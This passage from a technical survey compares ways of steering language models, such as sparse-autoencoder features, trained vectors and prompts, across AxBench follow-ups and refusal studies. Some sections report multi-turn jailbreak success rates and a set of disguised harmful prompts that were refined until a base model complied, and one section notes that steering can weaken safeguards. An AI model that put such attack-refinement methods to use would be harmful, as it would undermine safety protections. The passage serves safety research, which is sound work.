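The vector in the last row uses a preference objective like that of RePS. It scored high on AxBench (0.769, 0.886 and 0.982), but steering with it removed almost all arithmetic ability. PrOSV did far less damage, but it left the concept out more often on these long prompts. Its overall steering scores in this test were 0.39 and 0.58 on the two Gemma models, compared with 1.03 and 1.33 for prompting.

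### What each new concept costs

A prompt needs only a description of the concept. These methods also need some combination of examples, training and a suitable SAE.

| Method | For each new concept | Shared by all concepts at a layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 144 examples, a training run and a search for the strength | A search for training settings |
| RePS | 72 instructions with two responses each, a training run and a search for the strength | A search for training settings |
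| PrOSV | 72 instructions, with two responses each for the best version, and a training run | A search for training settings |
| PSR | 72 instructions, each with a steering prompt and a response, and a training run | A search for training settings |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | A matching SAE feature and a search for the strength | An SAE and the measured effects of 50,000 vectors |
| SAE-cleaned vector | Texts with and without the concept, and a search for $k$, $m$ and the strength | An SAE |

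In AxBench, a language model writes the training responses from a short description of the concept, so an operator who can have these examples generated could put the same description in a prompt instead. Training makes more sense when the operator will use the concept many times or when users may try to override a prompt.

SAE-Targeted Steering needs no labeled examples for each concept, but its initial measurements take a lot of computation. If each of the 50,000 vectors requires 896 texts of 32 tokens, the number that Chalnev and colleagues used to measure individual features, the model has to generate about 1.4 billion tokens. After that, a vector for any SAE feature takes only a short calculation. The method is limited to concepts that the SAE contains. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no feature specifically for London, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general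 and the United Kingdom.

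## Labelling features from human tags, and predicting which will steer, 2026

The methods that caught up with prompting train a new direction for each concept, so their results don't show whether the features already in an SAE steer badly or AxBench's labels named the wrong concepts for them. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second possibility by replacing Neuronpedia's machine-written labels with tags that people had given to their own posts. Their full title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, is a reply to AxBench's, although the abstract calls the paper a "partial rebuttal".

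### Matching features to tags

The tags come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users label each post by topic. A post about American baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb". Jørgensen and Hansen used eleven forums: academia, biology, chemistry, computer science, cooking, history, law, literature, physics, politics and sports. They ran the posts and comments through Gemma-2-9B, encoded the activations with an SAE, and matched features to tags separately for each forum.

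1. For each feature and each post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. Treat the feature as a classifier that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold, and try 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.
3. Score every pair of a feature and a tag by how well the predictions match the real tags, using the best threshold.
4. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts.
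5. Drop features with an output score below 0.001.
6. Keep the 50 best pairs.

The matching score is a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature flags). A feature with high precision and low recall for "baseball" might really stand for home runs, and one with the reverse might stand for sport in general. Ordinary F1 also depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for common and rare tags hard to compare. The calibrated version treats every tag as if it appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$:

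$$F1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}}.$$

TPR is the share of tagged posts that the feature flags, FNR is the share of tagged posts it misses, and FPR is the share of untagged posts it flags. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies the FPR by 999. Suppose one feature flags 80 percent of baseball posts and 0.1 percent of other posts, while a second flags 50 percent and 0.01 percent. The first feature scores higher when $\pi_0$ is 0.5 (0.89 to 0.67), but the second scores higher when $\pi_0$ is 0.001 (0.63 to 0.57).

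They chose a strict setting because people tag the main topic of a post and leave out minor ones. Someone who mentions Europe while asking about PhD applications may not add a "Europe" tag. A heavy penalty on false positives favors high thresholds, so a feature gets credit mainly for posts that dwell on the topic.

Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the matched feature to steer the model, as Templeton and colleagues did. For each pair, they test 20 target values from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions, which gives 400 answers. They choose the best value on three quarters of the instructions and score it on the rest. For comparison, they prompt the model as AxBench did, using the same tags.

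### Scores near LoRA's and below prompting's

Jørgensen and Hansen tested layers 17 and 32, using the sparsest 131,000-feature SAEs in Gemma Scope, in which about ten features are active at each token. They plot the scores for each forum but don't tabulate them. On several forums, the matched features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on this model and plain SAE features averaged 0.17. On those forums, the matched features therefore scored more than three times the AxBench average for plain SAE features.

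Prompting stayed ahead. Its score on the Stack Exchange tags was also higher than its 1.07 in AxBench, possibly because Gemma interprets a tag like "baseball" more reliably than many of Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA's score is also a modest target by later standards, since a single vector trained with RePS reached 0.892 at layer 20 of the same model in 2025.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts by checking how clearly the concept appeared in steered answers. They tuned only at layer 32 and on seven forums, leaving out chemistry, computer science, cooking and politics, so the results for those four forums and for layer 17 are the better test of the method. They say the comparison with prompting was mostly similar across forums.

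On the concept score alone, the matched features came close to prompting, whereas randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's labels had been far behind. So much of the remaining gap in the overall score probably comes from fluency and relevance. For example, when the model was steered with a feature tagged "formula-1" and asked for the third verse of a Rick Astley song, it invented lyrics about pole position and the starting grid, and the judge gave the answer a 1 on all three scores.

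The narrower gap between the features and prompting also suggests that the features' improvement wasn't only due to the judge finding the tags easier to recognize, since that should help prompted answers too.

### What the ablations show about labels and features

Better scores could come from more accurate labels or from better features. To separate the two effects, Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random features that also had Neuronpedia labels. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, so part of the improvement comes from which features the pipeline keeps.

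Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly. This is surprising because the rest of the pipeline measures only when a feature is active, and choosing good detectors hadn't helped AxBench's SAE-A. But AxBench needed an SAE-A feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches from the 13 million possible pairs of 100 tags and 131,000 features. The stricter matching score, the human-written posts and the simpler topics may also have helped, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

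SAEs with more active features per token steered about as well as the sparsest ones, which fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability and steering correlate mainly in very sparse SAEs. Calibrating F1 may not matter much. Ordinary F1 did badly in early trials but well in a later run, probably because Jørgensen and Hansen had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

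Changing the model mattered more, as the same pipeline failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs. The main result therefore rests on one model and its SAEs.

### Whether the pipeline answers AxBench

The pipeline starts with features and keeps the concepts that match them, so it has the same selection problem as the filtered test by Arad and colleagues. The minimum of 50 posts may narrow the choice further toward popular topics, which Jørgensen and Hansen suspect an SAE is more likely to have learned.

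They reran only prompting and plain SAE features. They took the scores for LoRA, DiffMean and the other methods from Wu and colleagues, who published them for AxBench's own concepts at layers 20 and 31. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, and DiffMean and LoRA might have too. The matched features clearly exceed DiffMean's published average of 0.24 on this model, but that doesn't show which method would score higher on the same tags.

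DiffMean would have been easy to run, because the posts with a tag and the posts without it are the two sets it needs. The pipeline requires at least 50 tagged posts per concept, and AxBench's DiffMean vectors used 72 texts with the concept, so the matched features don't have the advantage of needing less labeled data.

Choosing a separate strength for each feature doesn't explain the higher scores, since AxBench did the same and random Neuronpedia features scored about as badly in both tests. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped those features with the full encoder, which adds to the doubts about AxBench's much lower score for clamping.

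The title's claim therefore holds for only some of AxBench's baselines, and only by comparison with scores on other concepts. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still performs best. Jørgensen and Hansen see feature steering as useful in research, where turning a feature up can test whether its label is right, but they don't recommend it for production use.

### A label for when a feature is active

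Like an automatic label, a human tag describes the text on which a feature is active, which may not predict the effect of steering with it. Steering with a feature tagged "equipment" made Gemma answer a request about environmentally friendly holidays with advice about shoes, and the judge marked the concept as absent. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that steering at a single strength isn't enough to check a label. They steer at several strengths, with one feature or several, and compare the results with random directions.

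They first asked small chat models introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, because the answers use a narrow vocabulary. They then looked for SAE features that were more active on those answers than on recipes and car-repair instructions. One such feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on statements that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions, so they labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". They added its decoder direction at different strengths while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each strength.

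| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning up a feature labelled as being for disclaimers made disclaimers rarer, contrary to what the label suggests. At +500, the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature's role in ordinary text but not the direction's effect at other strengths.

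The new voice was seldom fully coherent. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for looping or very short text flagged none of the steered answers, so studies that rely on such checks can miss serious damage. AxBench's judge might detect it when grading fluency.

In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar disclaimer feature at strength 200 raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent, and 88.9 percent passed the stricter test. Disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, as expected from the feature's label, but the shift to "we" was unexpected. The result comes from 36 answers to three questions.

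Other features behaved more simply. Adding one labeled for humans creating art raised the rate of philosophical vocabulary from 50.0 percent at strength zero to 98.6 percent at +500, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Another, labeled for metaphysical questions, seemed to reverse at +1000, but 88.9 percent of those answers were word loops or nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features using a rule fixed in advance and found no further coherent reversal. Even the original disclaimer feature failed the rule. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the strengths that change its voice, but it leaves only one or two features that clearly support the claim.

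### Features that do different damage together

An operator who tests features one at a time may also misjudge their combined effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features at strength 500: the disclaimer feature, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but subtracting all three produced answers laid out like a recipe with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers.

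Three nearly perpendicular directions add up to a push almost twice as long as one, so the researchers also compared pushes of similar size.

| What they subtracted | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

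The size of the push doesn't explain the placeholder codes. But the other sets of three also did damage. The standard check flagged between 8.3 and 54.2 percent of their answers, compared with 4.2 percent for the original three, so the original set is unusual in the kind of damage it does, not the amount.

The size of the push explains more of the effect when the features are added. Adding all three at strength 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9 percent of recipes and technical explanations, while adding the philosophy feature alone at that strength put it into none. Doubling the single feature's strength, which makes the push about as long as that of all three together, raised its figure to 55.6 percent. In both cases, the vocabulary was so repetitive that the outputs were poor examples of steering.

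### Predicting how much force a feature needs

Finding a suitable strength for each feature takes many trial runs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the SAE's decoder directions could predict the result of steering without running the model. They selected features that were active on safety-related prompts and affected the model's output. For each feature, they found the lowest of eight strengths that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least ten percentage points.

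The main predictor is crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also moves the activation 4 units along the other. A crowded feature should therefore need less steering strength when its neighbors also promote refusal. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the strength required. A negative value means that more crowded features tended to need less.

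| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | about 0 |

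The prediction is accurate enough to help choose which features to try first, at least in Gemma. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it separated features that needed a strength of 3 or less from the rest with an AUROC of 0.822, but the other reported conditions ranged from 0.610 to 0.736. Crowding didn't predict the exact strength a feature needed. At layer 24 of the 2B model, steering broke the text so often that the relationship disappeared. In Qwen, features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, contrary to the theory.

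The measurements are also coarse. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so the task was mostly to sort them into three groups. The list of phrases used to count refusals caught only 57.5 percent of those an independent judge identified. Khan and colleagues argue that this error weakens the measured correlations and that the true relationship is probably stronger.

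For evidence of the mechanism, Khan and colleagues compared each feature's neighbors with an overall refusal direction. The neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with it as those of hard-to-steer features. However, they computed the refusal direction by averaging the decoder directions of the selected features, so a feature near many other selected features would be close to that average even if none of them caused refusals.

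A feature that needs less strength also doesn't necessarily steer better. If a crowded feature works by moving its neighbors, it may bring in their unrelated effects. Khan and colleagues left this for future work, so their method predicts how much strength a feature needs but not how coherent the answer will be.

### Why the top-ranked features aren't the best set

Many SAE methods steer with a hundred or more features at once. They rank features by how differently each one activates on texts with and without a behavior, then add up the decoder directions of the top $k$, weighted by each feature's average value. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) show in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that this ranking often misses useful features. Wang and Zou also worked on the earlier comparison of interpretability and steering.

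When Liu and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then leveled off or fell, so some lower-ranked features were useless or harmful. They also kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, and the experiment doesn't show how to recognize a good set in advance.

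They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Only some of these may rank highly, though the others may steer just as well. Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection, works down the ranking and adds each core feature together with its nearest neighbors from a larger pool, until it has $k$ features. It multiplies each neighbor's average value by its similarity to the closest core feature, so a neighbor with an average value of 5 and a similarity of 0.4 gets a weight of 2.

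Liu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, detoxification, and conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and information in the prompt. The table gives detoxification success rates for four ways of ranking features, before and after adding neighbors.

| Ranked by | Llama-2-7B | With neighbors | Gemma-2-2B | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average value | 80.8% | 85.3% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
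| Difference in how often active | 73.1% | 74.6% | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| Both differences | 72.3% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Mutual information | 76.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 75.5% |

Adding neighbors improved all 24 results for these models across the three tasks, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. It also improved 11 of the 12 results for Gemma-3-12B. Adding neighbors had little effect on fluency.

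The comparison with contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means vector, matters more for the dispute over SAEs because it reverses AxBench's ranking of single features and DiffMean. On detoxification, the vector succeeded 67.9 percent of the time on Llama and 70.8 percent on Gemma, below every SAE method. The SAE methods also did better than the vector on sentiment with both models and on knowledge conflicts with Llama, even without neighbors, but did worse on knowledge conflicts with Gemma.

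Some of that advantage may come from steering harder. On Llama's sentiment task, ranking by average value raised success from 45.0 percent with the vector to 59.7 percent, but fluency fell from 4.37 to 3.98. Ranking by mutual information raised success further, to 65.6 percent, with a smaller drop in fluency, to 4.26. The fluency measure is based only on short sequences of words, so it doesn't capture whether an answer is relevant. The experiments also had no prompting baseline.

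*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares sets of features with prompting. With 100 features in Gemma-2-9B, its method scored higher than an instruction on five of seven steering targets. But the paper reports the best score from 17 strengths and two values of another setting, counting only outputs that met a minimum score for format. It also uses its own measure of success, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat prompting on AxBench.

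The evidence for the neighbor method is also uncertain. Before adding neighbors, ranking by average value on Gemma scored 73.8 percent on detoxification in the main results but 68.6 percent in a separate ablation, a difference larger than any of the 24 gains. Within the ablation, however, adding true neighbors beat adding randomly chosen features by 2 to 6 points under every ranking, which is better evidence that similarity helps.

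Features with similar directions weren't always about similar topics. For a feature labeled as anger, the method found neighbors for profanity and negative emotions, with similarities of about 0.2. For a feature labeled as differing perspectives in relationships, it found a programming-error feature with a similarity of 0.44, which would give it more than twice the relative weight of the anger feature's neighbors. Either the method is adding irrelevant features or the labels, which come from Neuronpedia, are wrong.

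## Steering behaviours such as refusal, 2024 to 2026

AxBench gives credit for a topic wherever it appears in an answer. Refusal is a harder target, because a good assistant refuses some requests and answers the rest. An intervention that made a model refuse everything would produce the behaviour but make the model useless. Researchers must therefore measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, and check how the intervention affects performance on other tasks. Prompts had no clear lead in earlier tests of behaviours. On Llama 2, contrastive activation addition beat a system prompt on four of seven behaviours, though not on refusal, and Anthropic's study of social bias found no clear winner between prompts and features.

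### One refusal feature against a safety prompt

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped a single feature to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. Phi-3 Mini is a small Microsoft model that had already been through extensive safety training. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the model's sixth layer.

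To find the feature, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, rather than relying on automatic labels. Then they clamped candidates to 12 and counted refusals on 250 questions from Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently. Like the output score, this procedure selects a feature by its effect on what the model writes, but it measures refusal directly.

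The experiment's two competing methods were a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before responding, and attention steering, which makes 64 of the model's attention heads attend more to that prompt. The experiment did not test a DiffMean vector. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Attention steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
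|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 71.5 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
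| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

On Wild Guard, clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The model refused more often in general but was no better at distinguishing the two. The system prompt had a similar but smaller effect, raising refusals by 11 and 12 points respectively.

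XSTest uses simpler requests, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. The prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 6 points and of harmless ones by 34, while the feature at 10 raised them by 1.5 and 15 points respectively. Neither change looks worthwhile for a model that already refused nine in ten of the harmful requests.

In the multi-turn attacks, average success rates were similar with the prompt and the stronger clamp, but rates on individual topics differed. Attacks about malware succeeded 7.8 percent of the time with the prompt and 40.4 percent with the feature clamped at 12. Attacks about Molotov cocktails succeeded 96.6 percent of the time with the prompt and 45.5 percent with the clamp. The feature had its biggest advantage on Molotov cocktails, the topic O'Brien and colleagues had used to find it.

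The methods differed most in their effect on the model's general ability. The prompt left all three accuracy scores within two or three points of normal. Clamping the feature at 12 cut the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by more than half. It also removed three quarters of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing scores 25 percent.

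O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so its lower accuracy came from wrong answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether refusal caused the loss, they clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead, and accuracy could fall even further. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A milder clamp on a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests from 59.8 to 80.0 percent but lowered the MMLU score from 68.0 to 59.1. Bao and colleagues later found arithmetic losses with trained vectors, which also indicates that constant steering at every token can damage unrelated abilities, whether the direction comes from an SAE or from training.

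One remedy is to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious or gives an uncertain result. That would leave most harmless requests unsteered, but the classifier would have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which the feature did badly. Other researchers have looked for better features. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, criticize SAE methods for lacking a systematic way to select features and to weigh safety against usefulness. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* uses SAE features to address the opposite problem, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

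### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, argue that earlier SAE methods fail on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks because they amplify refusal but leave in place whatever was leading the model toward the harmful answer. To test these methods, they built a set of 900 harmful prompts, each hidden in a plausible setting such as a crowdfunding campaign for an independent film, and paired each one with a safe request from the same setting. Language models wrote the prompts and revised them until revision stopped making them more effective against Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which gave a harmful response to 90.3 percent of the final versions.

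REINS works in three steps.

1. Let the unsteered model begin its answer, and rank the SAE features by how much each one supports that opening, measured by its value times its gradient.
2. Set the highest-ranked features to zero at every token of the answer.
3. Raise a fixed set of refusal features, but only for the first few tokens.

The features in the second step depend on the prompt, because different harmful answers draw on different features. The refusal features come from a single calibration on 16 examples, made by combining four refusal instructions with four refusal answers. For each feature $j$, Ding and colleagues calculate

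$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{\text{refusal}} - \max\left(\mu_j^{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_j^{\text{harmful}}\right),$$

where the three terms are the feature's average values on refusals, on ordinary answers and on harmful answers. A feature that averages 5 on refusals and 4.5 on ordinary answers gets at most 0.5, since it probably reflects the assistant's usual tone. One that averages 3 on refusals, 0.5 on ordinary answers and 0.2 on harmful ones gets 2.5. The method favors features with large differences, also taking their layer and the kind of text that activates them into account, and raises each chosen feature in proportion to its $\Delta_j$.

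Ding and colleagues report that some earlier SAE methods steered too weakly, or in the wrong direction, to produce refusals. Others lowered the rate of harmful answers only because they made the text incoherent. A judge that checks only for harm will pass such text, so coherent refusals need to be counted as well as harmful answers. REINS did better than the earlier SAE methods on both measures, on the disguised prompts and on three established safety benchmarks, and it largely preserved accuracy on two difficult knowledge tests. A version that steers only when it classifies a prompt as risky reduced the side effects further.

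These tests used two base models, Qwen3.5-2B-Base and Qwen3.5-4B-Base. O'Brien and colleagues amplified a tendency to refuse that Phi-3 Mini had already learned in safety training, and a base model may have much less of this tendency to amplify. The poor results for earlier methods may therefore not apply to chat models. REINS beat other SAE methods, but that doesn't show how it compares with a safety prompt on a model trained to follow instructions.

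### Choosing which tokens to steer

REINS already treats the start of an answer differently from the rest. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, make the choice of tokens the whole method. They keep the direction and the strength fixed and allow the operator to steer only a set share of the tokens, called the budget. At token $t$,

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v,$$

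where $m_t$ is 1 if the method steers the token and 0 if it leaves it alone. The direction $v$ comes from an SAE. They pick the features whose average values rise most from neutral text to text with the behavior, and add up the decoder directions. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behavior.

Their simpler rule measures how far each activation already lies along the desired direction and steers the tokens that lie least far. It can't tell a single off-target word from a passage that is drifting away from the behavior. Their second rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), keeps a running record. With $e_t$ for the shortfall at the current token, measured against a chosen target level, it calculates

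$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t,$$

and steers the token with probability $p_t$, cut off at 0 and 1. The value of $\beta$ sets how quickly old tokens drop out of the record. The two $\kappa$ terms set how much the current token and the record count, and $p_0$ keeps the method within its budget.

With $\beta = 0.25$, $p_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa_p = 0.2$ and $\kappa_i = 0.4$, a token with a shortfall of 1 raises the record from 0 to 0.25 if the text has been on target until then, and the probability of steering is 0.6. If every recent token has also fallen short by 1, the record stays at 1 and the probability is 0.9.

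Feedback of this sort can overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the average shortfall stabilises if steering changes the next token's alignment roughly linearly. Giving the record more weight reduces but does not eliminate the remaining shortfall.

In tests on two base models and three targets, the two rules changed behaviour more than other ways of using the same budget, and they preserved fluency and variety best. CLABS did best when the budget was small. In the toxicity-reduction test, the two rules were the only ones whose output both judges preferred to unsteered text for following instructions, at every budget.

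Eshraghi and colleagues also reproduced the usual loss of fluency when a constant vector steers every token more strongly. But their main comparison is between methods that all leave some tokens unsteered, and it shows the value of choosing well which tokens to steer. A method that steers a fifth of the tokens also changes far fewer activations than a constant vector of the same strength, so part of any gain in fluency over that vector would come from steering less. The strength can also be varied, which had given Heyman and Vandeputte mixed results.

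### Fears, moods and personas

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) steered models toward 512 concepts, the most of any of these studies, using vectors made from prompts. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. *Science* published the study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in February 2026.

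To make a vector for the fear of marriage, the researchers take a few hundred general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. For half of them, they first tell the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. An algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. For a learned predictor $f$ and activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it computes

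$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

and takes the top eigenvector of $G$ as the steering vector. This is the direction along which small changes to an activation affect the prediction most. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept took less than a minute on one GPU and fewer than 500 examples. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. The team could not test closed models such as Claude.

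Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but in AxBench the internal methods hardly improved from the smaller Gemma to the larger one. These results can both be true, since they come from different methods, concepts and models. Larger models also follow instructions better, so greater steerability does not mean that the gap between vectors and prompts is narrowing.

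The study also claims that steering can improve a model's capabilities beyond standard prompting, and UC San Diego gives translating Python code into C++ as an example. Radhakrishnan went further, telling MIT News in an interview that the method could activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". The 512 concepts give this claim little support. Each vector comes from a prompt that tells the model to adopt the fear or persona, so every concept already has a prompt that changes the activations enough to train on. A vector might still express the concept more strongly than the prompt did, or combine with other vectors, and the study did find that concepts could be combined. It also found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards.

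### How much depends on one token

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), Davarmanesh and Wilson, working with Radhakrishnan from the original study, found that half of these concepts had failed in Llama-3.1-8B because of the token from which the activations were read. They kept the original examples and algorithm and changed only that token. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The original study had used the closing marker. The table gives the percentage of concepts that steered successfully.

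| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

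Steering succeeds for three quarters of the fears at the marker just before the closing one in the prompt. Someone who read only the closing marker would conclude that models represent moods as directions but mostly do not represent fears that way.

At each layer, the method in the last row picks whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction at the front of the prompt. This choice doesn't depend on the steering results, so any advantage the method has can't come from trying every token and keeping the best. Like prompting, the method relies on attention to carry the instruction to later tokens.

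Davarmanesh and colleagues made two further changes. They trained the algorithm to predict the amount of attention from a token to the instruction, whereas the original study used only a label for whether the instruction was present. A prompt therefore no longer counts as a full example of the concept when attention to its instruction is low. They also steered only at layers where attention to the instruction was significantly higher than chance. With all three changes, they successfully steered toward about 95 percent of the concepts. This figure is a share of concepts, so it can't be compared with an AxBench score.

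Choosing the token by attention also improved four other ways of computing a vector, including difference-in-means. This makes it harder to rank methods for steering behaviors. A difference-in-means vector may fail to produce a personality trait because it was computed from the wrong token, and an SAE feature may fail because it was labeled wrongly. AxBench averaged over all tokens to avoid depending on a single one, but this mixes tokens that carry the concept with many that don't.

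### Prompts and internal steering together

Two comparisons on written text included prompts from the start. In one, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had models summarize dialogues, news and scientific papers while steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the summaries. Steering vectors controlled these properties effectively, but at high strengths they consistently produced repetition and invented facts. Prompts preserved summary quality but affected the targeted property less. AxBench's instruct score could miss invented facts, which are a serious fault in a summary.

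The other comparison tested Autosteer, a method for steering with SAE features from Goodfire, a company that made tools for inspecting and steering models. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared Autosteer with plain prompting on ten steering goals, with 30 prompts for each, in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model graded how strongly each answer showed the target behavior and how coherent it was. Prompting did best overall. Autosteer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the target behavior than prompting did. The post describes the study as weekend-scale, and it tested only Goodfire's automatic choice of features, so it is weaker evidence about what a carefully chosen feature could do.

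The two studies differ on how strongly prompts steer, perhaps because one tested changes to a summary and the other a manner of answering. Both found that prompts harm the text less than internal steering does, and that combining the two has the strongest effect on the target. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, the combination produced less coherent text than the prompt alone. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that the combination worked best on five of their seven behaviors. Prompts were better than RePS vectors at keeping something out of an answer on every model tested, except when a user tried to override the prompt.

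### Reading a direction during an audit

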